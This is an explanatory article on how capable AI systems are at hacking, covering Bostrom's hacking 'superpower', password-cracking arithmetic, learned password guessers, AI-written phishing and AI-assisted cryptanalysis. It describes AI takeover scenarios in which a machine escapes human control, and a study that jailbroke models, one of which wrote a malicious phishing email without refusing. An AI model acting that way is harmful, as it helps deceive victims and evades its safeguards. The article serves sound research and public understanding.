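# How good AI systems are at hacking: passwords, encryption, software flaws and whole networks

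## The claim, and the different ways into a computer system

Hacking usually means getting into a computer, or getting it to do something, without its owner's permission. For most of the history of computing, it has depended on skilled people, who are scarce. Since the 2010s, some writers on artificial intelligence have claimed that advanced AI systems would end that scarcity by being unusually good at hacking.

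The claim has a strong form and a weaker one. The strong form is that a sufficiently advanced AI could easily break nearly any security, whether the target was a phone, a bank or a military network. The weaker form is that AI would match or exceed human experts at most hacking work but, like them, would still fail against some targets. Even the weaker form would matter a great deal if it were true, because anyone with enough computers can run many copies of a program, which is impossible with a human expert. But someone can accept the weaker form and still believe that no intelligence, however great, could crack a long random password. Anyone who holds the strong form has to explain how an AI would crack the password or get around it.

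### Where the claim comes from

The best-known statement of the claim is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He wanted to know what a machine far cleverer than people could do if it tried to take control of the world. He thought we couldn't learn this from an intelligence score, and wrote that even if we knew a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. So he listed six strategically important tasks and called very great skill at any of them a "superpower". The tasks are improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Hacking is on the list, according to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, because it would let a machine steal hardware, money and infrastructure and escape human control.

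Bostrom judges the machine's hacking ability relative to that of its opponents, including computer security experts. *Superintelligence 8* interprets his standard as stricter, requiring ability well beyond that of the rest of civilisation combined. On either reading, an AI that outclassed every human hacker would lack the superpower if the defenders had an equally good AI.

Bostrom's argument also moves from intelligence in general to hacking in particular and says little about computer security. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading group quotes, objected to the general claim that much more intelligence brings much more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brainpower over other animals gave humans enormous power. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect, and suggested that a supercomputer will perhaps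 be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. This is a fair objection when applied to hacking, though its strength depends on the kind of break-in.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned of AI catastrophe for two decades, defends something close to the strong form. One of his arguments points to feats that sound absurd but that human researchers have already achieved. His best example uses the power light on an electronic device. The steps of an encryption calculation draw slightly different amounts of current depending on the secret key, which slightly changes the brightness of a light on the same circuit. A phone camera can pick up this flicker because it reads its picture line by line, much faster than its frame rate suggests. Researchers recovered a 378-bit key from a Samsung phone this way by filming the power light of speakers plugged into the same USB hub. Yudkowsky reasons that if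 people can do this, a superintelligence would find routes that nobody has thought of closing.

The example is good evidence that defenders cannot list every way in beforehand. It is much weaker evidence for the words "with ease", because a surprising attack can still be slow, fussy and useless against most targets. This one works only if the device keeps using its key for about an hour while a camera films the light.

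Later writers brought the claim closer to existing technology. The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that attacks by people using AI tools would be especially effective, finely targeted and hard to trace. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that AI systems would find and exploit vulnerabilities at a speed, scale and scope that people cannot reach. He assumed no superintelligence and no malice on the machine's part, and he used "hacking" very broadly, to cover loopholes in tax codes and financial rules.

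He wrote that going through software code line by line is the kind of tedious job that suits a machine, if somebody can teach it to recognise a vulnerability. He saw "some reason" to expect AI systems to become very good at this eventually, but thought wholly autonomous attacks were years away. In a shorter piece for Wired, *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), he added that AI's skill at finding vulnerabilities should favour defenders in the long run, after a dangerous transition.

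The weaker form of the claim can also rest on the number of AI copies alone. *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes a hypothetical planet with a huge and growing population of highly skilled people who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. This would be alarming even if none of them were geniuses, and the essay argues that enough copies of a "merely human-level" AI would put us in the same position.

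### What "unusually skilled" can mean

Much of the disagreement over whether AI is unusually skilled at hacking comes from people measuring it against different things.

Human experts are the most natural yardstick, but "better than experts" can mean almost anything unless conditions such as success rate and cost are specified. An AI might, for example, solve a problem only after a thousand costly attempts. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a set of published forecasts about AI, measures tasks by how long they would take a top professional team of five. An AI's "hacking horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For its forecasts on one set of security puzzles, the *Security Forecast* also requires the AI to cost no more than the humans would.

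Another way to judge a model's hacking ability is to compare it with the same model's performance at other work. A model might be much better at finding software flaws than at planning a budget or designing an experiment. That would suggest that dangerous hacking ability will appear before other dangerous abilities. It would not show that the model is good at hacking in absolute terms, because a model can be weak at hacking and even weaker at everything else.

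Finally, whether an AI can defeat real defences depends on the defences as well as the AI. An amateur can get into a neglected server, but a well-run network with people watching it may keep out a very able attacker. A model could beat most human contestants at security puzzles and still get caught within minutes on a bank's network. Its chances of success can also change when a company improves its security, even if the model stays the same.

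### The ways in

"Breaking security" can mean several activities, and intelligence helps much more with some than with others.

The simplest way in is to guess a secret. For example, someone who finds a phone on a train might try the owner's birthday as the passcode. Cleverness helps the finder choose which codes to try first, especially if the owner chose something memorable. If the code is random, success depends only on how many codes are possible and how fast the phone accepts guesses.

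An attacker can also try to break the cipher that scrambles data. When a customer in a café buys something online, the card number crosses the wireless network in scrambled form. A stranger at the next table can record it but cannot read it without the key or a mathematical shortcut. Looking for such shortcuts is called cryptanalysis. It requires insight, but even an insightful attacker will fail if the cipher has no shortcut.

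An attacker can exploit a flaw in software without knowing a password or breaking encryption. Suppose an online shop puts the order number in the web address of each order page, but the programmer forgot to check that the order belongs to the customer viewing it. A customer who mistypes one digit would then see a stranger's order and home address. Schneier writes that modern applications generally have hundreds if not thousands of bugs, and that Windows 10 has about 50 million lines of code. Most bugs are at worst annoying. A bug matters for security if an attacker can trigger it on purpose and gain something from it.

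Other ways in leave the technology untouched. An attacker can call a new employee, claim to be from the IT department, and persuade them to read out a login code. An attacker can also get into someone's work email with a password that leaked from a hobby forum years ago, if she used the same password for both. In each case the system works as its designers intended but lets in the wrong person. Schneier regards the phone call as a hack of trust and authority much more than of any computer.

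An attacker needs only one of these routes and will usually take the easiest. Even if modern encryption is unbreakable, an AI might still be able to read somebody's email by another route. The strong form of the claim therefore does not require an AI to defeat ciphers and random passwords, as long as some other way in is nearly always open.

### Flaws, fixes and the course of an intrusion

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, configuration or design that lets someone do something the owner did not allow. An *exploit* is the program or sequence of inputs that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Finding a vulnerability and writing a working exploit for it are separate jobs, and the second can be much harder. A *patch* is the maker's fix for the flaw. It protects only the machines whose owners install it, so an old and well-known flaw can stay useful to attackers for years. A *zero-day*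 is a flaw the maker does not know about, so no patch exists for it.

An intruder who gets into a computer system usually has more to do. For example, an intruder might want the customer records of a company that rents out building equipment.

1. The intruder gains first access through an old web portal for complaints, which has a vulnerability that the company never patched. This gives control of one machine, and only with the limited rights of the portal's own software.
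2. Next come wider privileges. On that machine an administrator has left a file containing a password, and with it the intruder can do anything the administrator can.
3. The same password works on other machines, so the intruder moves from the portal to a file server and from there to the accounts department, learning the layout of the network on the way.
4. The intruder reaches the goal, the customer database, and copies it out slowly enough to avoid notice.

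The real break-in at the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017 went much like this. According to Schneier, the Chinese military used a vulnerability in a software package called Apache Struts to enter a consumer complaint portal. From there the attackers moved to other parts of the network and found usernames and passwords that let them into still more of it. Over four months they downloaded personal information about 147 million people.

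Completing a chain of steps is harder than completing any one of them. Suppose an intrusion has five steps and an attacker has a 90% chance of getting through each, independently of the others. The chance of completing all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. At 70% a step, it drops to about 17%. Real intrusions are less simple, because attackers can retry a failed step or go around it, and defenders who notice one step can shut down the rest. Still, because the chances multiply, skill at single security puzzles may not carry over to whole networks.

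It also explains why much of the concern is about *agents*. A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line. It issues a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, over many steps, which is how an intrusion has to be carried out. Companies that release models to the public try to block such use with *safeguards*, meaning refusals, filters and monitoring. A model may appear less capable with its safeguards on than with them off, so any test result depends on which version was tested.

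### Automated hacking before language models

Machines were attacking and defending software without human help some years before capable language models existed. In 2014 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a contest called the Cyber Grand Challenge, and more than 100 teams signed up. In the 2015 qualifying round, the teams' systems had to find and repair flaws in 131 programs, and together they found vulnerabilities in 99. Seven finalists met at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2016.

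The final was a form of capture the flag, a game in which hackers attack one another's computers while protecting their own. According to Schneier, the organisers supplied custom software that nobody had analysed before, and the machines had ten hours to find vulnerabilities in it, exploit them against the other machines and patch their own copies. Humans could not intervene. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* describes a semicircle of brightly coloured server racks on a hotel ballroom stage, where flickering lights were the only visible sign of the contest. A system called Mayhem, built by a Pittsburgh team, won the $2 million prize.

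The system with the best attack score combined two techniques. *Fuzzing* feeds a program enormous numbers of slightly altered inputs to see which make it crash. *Symbolic execution* treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would steer the program into a part that the random inputs have not reached. Both techniques are powerful but quite narrow, and none of the systems understood code the way a programmer does. The organisers had also simplified the environment so that programs could make only a few basic requests of the operating system, although some of the programs were themselves complex (one simulated particle physics, another played chess). The contest had no employees to deceive and no old passwords to find, so it covered only one way in, the exploiting of flaws. It showed that machines could do this from start to finish under simplified conditions.

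DEF CON held its usual contest for human teams the same week and invited Mayhem to enter. Mayhem came last. In 2021, Schneier expected the human teams to stay roughly as good as they were while the machines improved every year. He guessed that AI entrants would routinely beat the humans in less than a decade.

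## Guessing passwords and keys

Guessing takes very little skill. A computer tries one candidate after another until one works, which is called *brute force*. The time this takes is easy to calculate for a random secret.

Suppose a secret has L characters, each picked at random from an alphabet of A characters. The number of possible secrets is

N = Aᴸ

A computer that checks R candidates a second needs N/R seconds to try them all. On average it reaches the right one about halfway through, so the average time is

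N/(2R)

Neither formula depends on the guesser's intelligence. If the secret is random, every candidate is equally likely, so any k different guesses have a k/N chance of including the right one. A superintelligence would do no better than a simple program that started at "aaaaaaaa" and guessed in alphabetical order. To do better, it would need an advantage such as faster hardware, a secret less random than its owner believed, or a mathematical shortcut for breaking the cipher.

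### Three worked examples

A well-run website stores each customer's password only as a *password hash*, a scrambled form that nobody can directly unscramble. A thief who copies the hashes can still test a guess by scrambling it in the same way and checking whether the result matches one of them.

Specops' *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?*, published by a company that sells password-security software, gives speeds for this kind of checking. An RTX 5090, a graphics card made for gaming, computes 219.5 billion hashes a second with MD5, an old and very fast method. Taking that as R gives these average times:

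| Random secret | Candidates | Bits | One card | A thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 lower-case letters | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 38 | half a second | half a millisecond |
| 12 characters from the 94 on a keyboard | 4.8 × 10²³ | 79 | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| A 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ years | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ years |

The last row assumes a computer can test a key as quickly as it can compute an MD5 hash. The "bits" column shows how many times you have to double 1 to reach the number of candidates, so each extra bit doubles the work.

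Each added bit doubles the number of possible passwords. Ten doublings multiply that number by 1,024, so a machine that guesses a thousand times faster can search only about 10 more bits in the same time. One extra random keyboard character adds 6.6 bits, so two extra characters more than offset the added speed.

An AI that was good at making money or stealing computers could gather a lot of hardware, which would help it guess secrets of medium length. A million of these cards would find the 12-character password in about 12 days, but they would need about 300 years for a 14-character one and 25 trillion years for the 128-bit key.

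Ordinary progress in hardware has been slow by this measure. IBM's *The ‘Cracken’ in action* describes a password-cracking machine with eight GTX 1080 cards, a model released in 2016. The machine computed 334 billion hashes a second with NTLM, a hashing method that Windows uses. A single RTX 5090, released in 2025, computes 340 billion, which makes it about eight times as fast as one of the older cards. That is enough to search three more bits, or roughly half a random character, in the same time.

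The chips that run AI models don't help much either. On MD5, Nvidia's H200 reaches 124.4 billion hashes a second and AMD's MI300X reaches 164.1 billion. Both are well below the gaming card, although such a chip costs more than $30,000, according to Specops. Password cracking relies on 32-bit whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips are built for huge batches of low-precision decimal arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that the MI300X is stronger than the gaming card at whole-number arithmetic, but slower at cracking because the software is tuned for Nvidia. A person or an AI could write better software for it, but doubling its speed would only let it crack passwords with one more bit of randomness in the same time.

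### Lockouts, salts and slow hashes

Attackers can make billions of guesses a second only in *offline* guessing, when they have the hashes and can check guesses on their own machines. In *online* guessing, they have to submit each guess to the real login page or phone, which may slow them down or lock them out. *Pass2Edit*, a paper on guessing how people modify old passwords, cites a finding that 65% of top websites use such defences. It interprets guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, as setting a limit of 100 guesses.

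An attacker with 100 guesses has about a one in two billion chance of guessing a password of eight random lower-case letters, and a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit phone code. If the attacker could test guesses offline against an MD5 hash of the phone code, they would find it in a few millionths of a second. A short code can therefore be adequate on a phone that limits guesses but useless without that limit.

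*Fast, Lean, and Accurate* (Melicher, Ur and colleagues, 2016) describes three situations in which attackers can make large numbers of guesses. A service may fail to limit guesses properly, as many people believe happened before the 2014 theft of celebrities' photos from Apple's iCloud. Thieves may steal a database of password hashes. Or a password may protect an encryption key, as in many password managers and disk-encryption programs, so that anyone with a copy of the file can keep guessing without limit. Some tests of AI hacking cover only the theft of hashes, not the guessing. In the Zero Energy test, for example, the goal was to take a password hash from a network.

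One way websites can make stolen hashes much less useful is to add a *salt*, a random value that the site mixes into each password before hashing it and stores next to the result. Without salts, everyone who chose "monkey" has the same hash, so an attacker can hash "monkey" once and look for it across the whole database. With salts, the attacker has to hash it again for every user, so trying one guess on a million users takes a million hashes instead of one. Hash Suite, a cracking program, accordingly calculates its speed on salted hashes by multiplying the number of candidates it tests per second by the number of hashes. A salt doesn't slow an attack on a single user, because the salt is in the stolen database too.

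The other protection is a deliberately slow hash function. With one called bcrypt, at the easy setting used for benchmarks, the RTX 5090 drops from 219.5 billion guesses a second to about 305,000. A website can choose a harder setting, and each step up doubles the work. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, a post on the forum of the popular cracking program Hashcat, maxdha (2025) reported only about 9,900 guesses a second at a setting five steps higher and asked whether something was wrong. Five doublings should produce about that drop.

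At 9,900 guesses a second, finding a password of eight random lower-case letters takes four months on average, compared with half a second if it is hashed with MD5. The slower hash protects the password as much as adding about 24 bits of randomness would, which far outweighs a thousandfold increase in the attacker's speed. But an attacker could still try the million most popular passwords in under two minutes, so slow hashing doesn't protect people who use one of them.

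### Where learning helps

Few people pick passwords at random. In 2009 a leak from the company RockYou exposed more than 32 million passwords, and researchers have used the list ever since. Nearly 1% of RockYou's users had chosen "123456". *MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025) examined eight leaks, including RockYou, and found that nearly half of all passwords end in a digit. A machine can learn such habits and try the likely passwords first.

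Cracking programs exploited these habits long before neural networks did. Hashcat and another program, John the Ripper, start from a list of words and old passwords and apply rules written by people, such as replacing "a" with "@" or adding a digit. Other tools count patterns in leaked passwords, such as six letters followed by two digits, and try passwords that fit the most common patterns first. To be an advance, an AI system has to guess passwords better than these tools do.

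Melicher and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next character of a password from the characters before it. To find the probability of the password "bad", they multiply the network's probabilities that a password starts with "b", that "a" follows "b", that "d" follows "ba", and that the password ends after "bad". An attacker can then guess passwords in order, starting with the most probable.

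They tested it on passwords of at least eight characters that had to include upper-case and lower-case letters, a digit and a symbol. Within 10¹⁵ guesses, the network would find 70% of them and the next best method 57%. Below about 10¹⁰ guesses, its advantage over the best older methods was small or absent. The researchers calculated the results for larger numbers of guesses statistically, because producing 10¹⁰ guesses would have taken their unoptimised program about 16 days. At that rate, some 7,000 guesses a second, a crude tool could make vastly more guesses against a fast hash in the same time, though the quality of each guess matters more against a slow hash.

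*PassGAN* (2017) used a different design, in which one neural network produces imitation passwords and another is trained to tell them from real ones. With 360 million guesses, a standard set of Hashcat rules matched 31.8% of the RockYou passwords that were not in PassGAN's training data. PassGAN needed 5.06 billion guesses, 14 times as many, to match the same share. It was more useful as a supplement to the rules. Together they matched 48%, though part of the gain came simply from PassGAN's roughly seven billion additional guesses.

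Learned guessers can also be badly wrong. In the researchers' comparison, PassGAN guessed the password "pookypooky" after roughly 10⁸ attempts, while Melicher's older network assigned it such a low probability that it would have needed about 10²⁹. Brute force over all strings of ten lower-case letters would find it within 1.4 × 10¹⁴ attempts. Combining programs helps because they miss different passwords.

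PassGPT (2023) is a language model with the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but trained only on leaked passwords. According to the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2024), it recovered 41.9% of a test set, compared with 23.33% for the best models of PassGAN's type. PassGAN had not been very good, however, and at 10 million guesses on RockYou, PassGPT matched slightly fewer unseen passwords than Hashcat (4.25% versus 4.65%).

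That comparison comes from *PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, 2026). Its program, PassGPT+, starts from the original GPT-2, already trained on ordinary web text, and then trains on passwords. It matched 5.66% at the same number of guesses, about a fifth more than Hashcat. At 100,000 guesses Hashcat was still slightly ahead. At 100 million guesses PassGPT+ matched 22.53% and PassGPT 19.37%, with no figure for Hashcat. The test left out every password that appeared in the training data, including most of the popular ones, so these percentages understate how many real accounts' passwords would be guessed.

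Newer systems have not clearly beaten the 2016 network. Corrias and colleagues rebuilt six learning-based guessers and tested them under the same conditions. With 500 million guesses on RockYou, PassGAN matched 12.36% of passwords, PassGPT 48.85% and the 2016 network 60.47%. On the two hardest leaks, an older pattern-counting method came within a few percentage points of the 2016 network. Hashcat did worse on average than the best four learning-based methods, but the test put it at a disadvantage because the researchers kept only its first guesses. Hashcat applies every rule to one word before moving to the next, so on large leaks it got through only a small part of its word list.

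General-purpose language models are not good at guessing passwords without further training. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) tries to explain why. Zou, An and Wang, in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (2025), also note that models like the one behind ChatGPT have trouble guessing accurately. They therefore gave open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, extra training on leaked passwords. When the attacker knew nothing about the victim, these models' success rate was generally 2.87% to 17.07% higher than the best competing method's.

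The trained models did much better when the attacker had personal information about each victim, guessing the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of ordinary users within 100 guesses. This is worrying because even a careful website might allow 100 guesses online. A lockout that makes a random password practically impossible to guess may fail to protect someone who used a child's name and birth year. The tests used leaked data, though, and a real attacker would have to find the personal details and get all 100 guesses past the site's other defences.

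### The claim that AI cracks half of passwords in a minute

In 2023 the company Home Security Heroes said it had tested PassGAN on common passwords. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI Can Crack Most Common Passwords In Less Than A Minute*, the program cracked 51% of them in under a minute, 65% in under an hour, 71% in under a day and 81% in under a month. Many news sites repeated the figures as evidence of what AI could do.

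The passwords were old and weak. 9to5Mac reported that the company had used more than 15 million credentials from RockYou, the same leak PassGAN's creators had trained it on. About half of RockYou's passwords have seven characters or fewer. Without machine learning, a single RTX 5090 could try every possible keyboard password of that length, hashed with MD5, in about five minutes. It could try all the eight-character ones in under eight hours, bringing the total recovered to about 70% of the list. The card is newer than the claim, but the comparison shows that little of the headline result required AI.

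"Under a minute" is also meaningless unless we know how the passwords were hashed. A minute allows 13 trillion guesses at the MD5 speed above, but only about 600,000 at the bcrypt speed that maxdha reported. In its creators' own test, PassGAN matched only 34% of unseen RockYou passwords after 50 billion guesses, many of them repeats. The company's higher figure probably comes from an easier test.

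The company's cracking times look much like those for brute force. For passwords made only of digits, the time rises from 25 seconds at 12 characters to 3 minutes at 13, 36 minutes at 14 and 5 hours at 15. That is roughly tenfold per digit, as the formula N = Aᴸ predicts for a machine that tries every number. Digital Trends quoted the company's estimate of 14 billion years for 15-character passwords that mix letters, digits and symbols.

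In *AI can crack your passwords (and other very old news)*, a reply written for 1Password, which sells a password manager, Barker (2023) agreed that AI can crack passwords but told readers not to worry. Her employer benefits when people use long random passwords, but the arithmetic supports her advice for people who use them. People with short or common passwords did have reason to worry, and had for years.

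A later test suggests the same. Gadget Review's *Gaming GPUs Can Crack Your Passwords In Minutes* reports that the security company Kaspersky analysed 231 million leaked passwords in 2026. One RTX 5090 graphics card cracked 48% of them within a minute and 60% within an hour when they were hashed with MD5. These figures are close to those of 2023, and the article attributes them to fast gaming hardware and a weak hash.

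### Getting passwords without guessing them

A strong password gives no protection if its owner types it into a fake login page or a malicious program records the keystrokes, and little if the owner reuses it on a site that leaks it. Melicher and colleagues mention that attackers got into 20 million accounts on the Chinese shopping site Taobao because their owners had reused passwords. Attackers may also bypass the password by abusing the reset procedure or a fault in the login check. In a 2024 talk, Openwall, the group behind John the Ripper, described such routes as possibly "best when they work".

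Theft of this kind is very common. According to Specops, Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found stolen credentials in 88% of attacks on web applications. The figure doesn't show how the thieves got the credentials, and some may have come from cracked hashes, but an attacker who can buy a working password or find one in an old leak doesn't need to guess it.

Language models can help most directly with *phishing*, sending messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful link. A model can write fluent messages in many languages and adapt each one to its reader at very little cost.

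In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each volunteer received between one and three messages. The researchers got these by *jailbreaking* AI models, which means wording requests to get past the models' safeguards. Anyone who clicked the link saw a page explaining the study. Meta AI wrote one of the emails that people clicked on, without refusing or giving a warning, even though the request stated its malicious purpose. The study shows that AI-written phishing emails can fool people, but not whether they work better than a human scammer's, because the volunteers received only AI-written ones.

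A more recent experiment, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), did make a comparison, showing one group of participants three AI-written emails aimed at a particular person and another group three real phishing emails of the same kind. Both groups also saw two harmless emails. The participants only rated the messages, because the researchers thought that sending them to their intended targets would raise serious ethical concerns. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied how much the AI-written emails drew on details of each participant's work, and asked participants whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. Someone who calmly judges an email in a study may act differently on a busy morning, so neither experiment measures how often real attacks succeed.

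Second factors and passkeys limit what an attacker can do with a stolen password. A *second factor* is an extra proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It stops both an attacker who has only an old leaked password and the 100-guess attack on somebody whose personal details the attacker knows. It does not fully stop phishing, because a fake page can collect the code as well and pass it to the real site within seconds. A caller pretending to be from the IT department can also ask for the code.

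A *passkey* replaces the password with a random secret key that is far too long to guess and stays on the owner's device or in their password manager. When the owner logs in, the website sends a new challenge, and the device signs it with the key. The website can check the signature but never receives the key, so a thief who steals the website's database gets nothing he could use to log in. Each passkey also works only with the web address for which the owner created it, so even if a fake page fools the owner, the device will not produce a signature that works on the real site.

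Passkeys are already widely used. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes them, reports that more than 500 million Amazon customers have enabled one. But many accounts still accept a password too, so an attacker can target the weaker password instead. Even if an account accepts only a passkey, an attacker may take over the owner's device, steal the token that keeps a browser logged in, or persuade support staff to reset the account.

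## Breaking the mathematics of encryption

Cryptanalysis may find a shortcut that avoids most of the search for a random key, although cleverness does not speed up the search itself. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have no such shortcut. Cryptographers trust them because many skilled people have looked for one over many years and failed. An AI better at mathematics than those people might find one.

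### How an idea can remove most of the search

Websites and software makers have used RSA for decades to exchange keys and sign files. Each user picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone who works out the primes from the product can read the user's messages and forge the user's signature. In RSA-2048, the product is 2,048 binary digits long and each prime is about 1,024.

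The crude attack is trial division, which means dividing the product by one number after another until one divides it exactly. The smaller prime could be anything up to about 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits, so the attacker may have to try up to that many candidates.

A better method is to write the number as a difference of two squares. For 8,051, the next square up is 90², or 8,100, and the difference is 49, or 7². So 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Dividing by each prime in turn would have taken 23 attempts to reach 83.

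For a number as large as an RSA product, an attacker would almost never find suitable squares by chance like this. The best method known for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, builds them. It collects a huge number of partial results that involve only small primes, then multiplies some of them together so that every prime appears an even number of times, which makes the product a square.

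Cryptographers estimate that this attack on RSA-2048 takes about 2¹¹² steps, fewer than the original search by a factor of 2⁹¹². At a billion billion steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, it would still take about 160 million years.

The shortcut also explains why RSA keys are so long. Lengthening a key from 2,048 to 3,072 bits raises the rated work of breaking it only from 2¹¹² to about 2¹²⁸. The best known attacks on AES, the standard cipher for scrambling data, are barely faster than trying every key, so a 128-bit AES key is about as hard to break as a 3,072-bit RSA key.

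A large quantum computer, which would use the physics of very small particles to calculate, could run a far better factoring method and break RSA. It would also break *elliptic-curve* cryptography, a newer method that does the same jobs as RSA with keys of about 256 bits. No such computer exists yet. *Post-quantum cryptography* means encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

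### What counts as a break

Cryptographers often call a cipher broken once somebody finds an attack that takes clearly less work than its designers promised, even if the attack is still impractical. Suppose the designers promised 2¹²⁸ steps and a new attack needs 2¹⁰⁰. That is 268 million times less work, but a supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need 40,000 years. If the new attack needed only 2⁶⁰ steps, the same machine would finish in about a second.

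Encryption methods are sometimes broken completely. SIKE was a candidate in NIST's competition to choose post-quantum methods, and researchers eventually broke it without AI, in an hour on a laptop.

A break in the mathematics also differs from a flaw in the software that carries it out. Heartbleed, a bug made public in 2014, let attackers read the memory of web servers, including keys and passwords. The ciphers on those servers were sound, and a patch fixed the bug. A mathematical flaw is present in every correct implementation of the cipher, so users have to move to longer keys or another cipher.

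### Anthropic's attacks of July 2026

The first flaws AI systems found in encryption were in the software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. In July 2026, Anthropic went on to publish attacks on the mathematics itself.

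| Target | Best earlier attack | Anthropic's attack | Practical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | Yes |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | No |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | No |
| AES-128, 7 of its 10 rounds | needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster | No |
| LEA, 13 of its 24 rounds | 2⁸⁶ | under an hour on a desktop | Yes |

The figures for the two larger HAWK sizes come from The Hacker News (2026). None of these attacks affects a system in use. HAWK was only a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, and the AES and LEA attacks work on deliberately weakened versions. Both ciphers repeat a scrambling step many times, and researchers remove some of the repetitions to see how much safety margin the full cipher has.

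HAWK relies on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but they did not know whether anybody could find one. Mythos found one. Anthropic says restoring HAWK's security would require keys twice as long, which would remove much of its appeal.

The AES attack stores a large table of intermediate results and looks up values in it. The earlier version had to try 256 possible values at one stage. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker can skip the guess. Even so, the attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than a quadrillion years.

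Each result cost about $100,000 in computing. The HAWK attack took 60 hours, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattices. People still had to direct the model. On AES, it first answered that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher, and a researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new.

Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in an AES attack that the model had produced in about a week. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptographer's blog, explains that the HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone can run the code on the small version of HAWK and see whether it recovers keys. According to the post, models are much better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones.

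Anthropic concluded that Claude can do cryptographic research at the level of top experts. The HAWK result supports this, because the scheme had survived two years of expert review. But these were the company's strongest results, and they don't show how often the model tried and failed.

### The lattice result of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four more papers, written with the help of unreleased Claude models. One concerned the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards that NIST has adopted. ML-KEM sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM.

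Both standards hide a secret in a long list of equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. School algebra would recover the secret if the answers were exact, but because of the errors, the attacker has to solve a problem much like finding the grid point nearest to a given spot in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

Unrelated equations would make the keys very large, so the designers built the equations from blocks in which each row of 256 numbers is nearly a shifted copy of the row before. Mathematicians call the result a *structured* lattice. The best practical attacks ignore this pattern, and cryptographers had assumed it gave attackers little help.

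Anthropic's paper describes a way for a quantum computer to use the pattern. If n is the length of a block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the work grows roughly as

n^(c × log n)

where c is a constant. To see why that is surprising, take c as 1, use logarithms to base 2, and double n from 1,024 to 2,048. The work rises from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹. An attack that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸.

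However, the formula describes very large blocks, and ML-KEM's blocks have only 256 numbers. At that size, the formula gives 2⁶⁴ if c is 1, but over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if c is 16. The exponent also grows with the number of blocks, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA add blocks to reach their higher security levels.

NIST intended the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit AES key, which is already far out of reach. The new attack would take vastly more computation than that. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a newly formed panel of university and industry cryptographers, estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) describes this as a number with at least 302 digits. An attacker with a large quantum computer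 would do better to use the older methods, although those would fail too.

The review group thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but left open whether any would make it practical. Ryan advised organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, though he thought cryptographers should reassess the strength of the keys. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, quoted in Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, said the gap between the theory and a practical attack remained very large.

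Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the long-run security of structured lattices. Its other three papers made it more confident in *unstructured* lattices, which lack the repeating pattern but are less efficient. It said it had found no better attack on either kind using ordinary computers. The review group mentioned separate recent attacks that use ordinary computers and are based on a mathematical result from OpenAI. It called them only slightly faster than exponential and did not say how much computation they would need.

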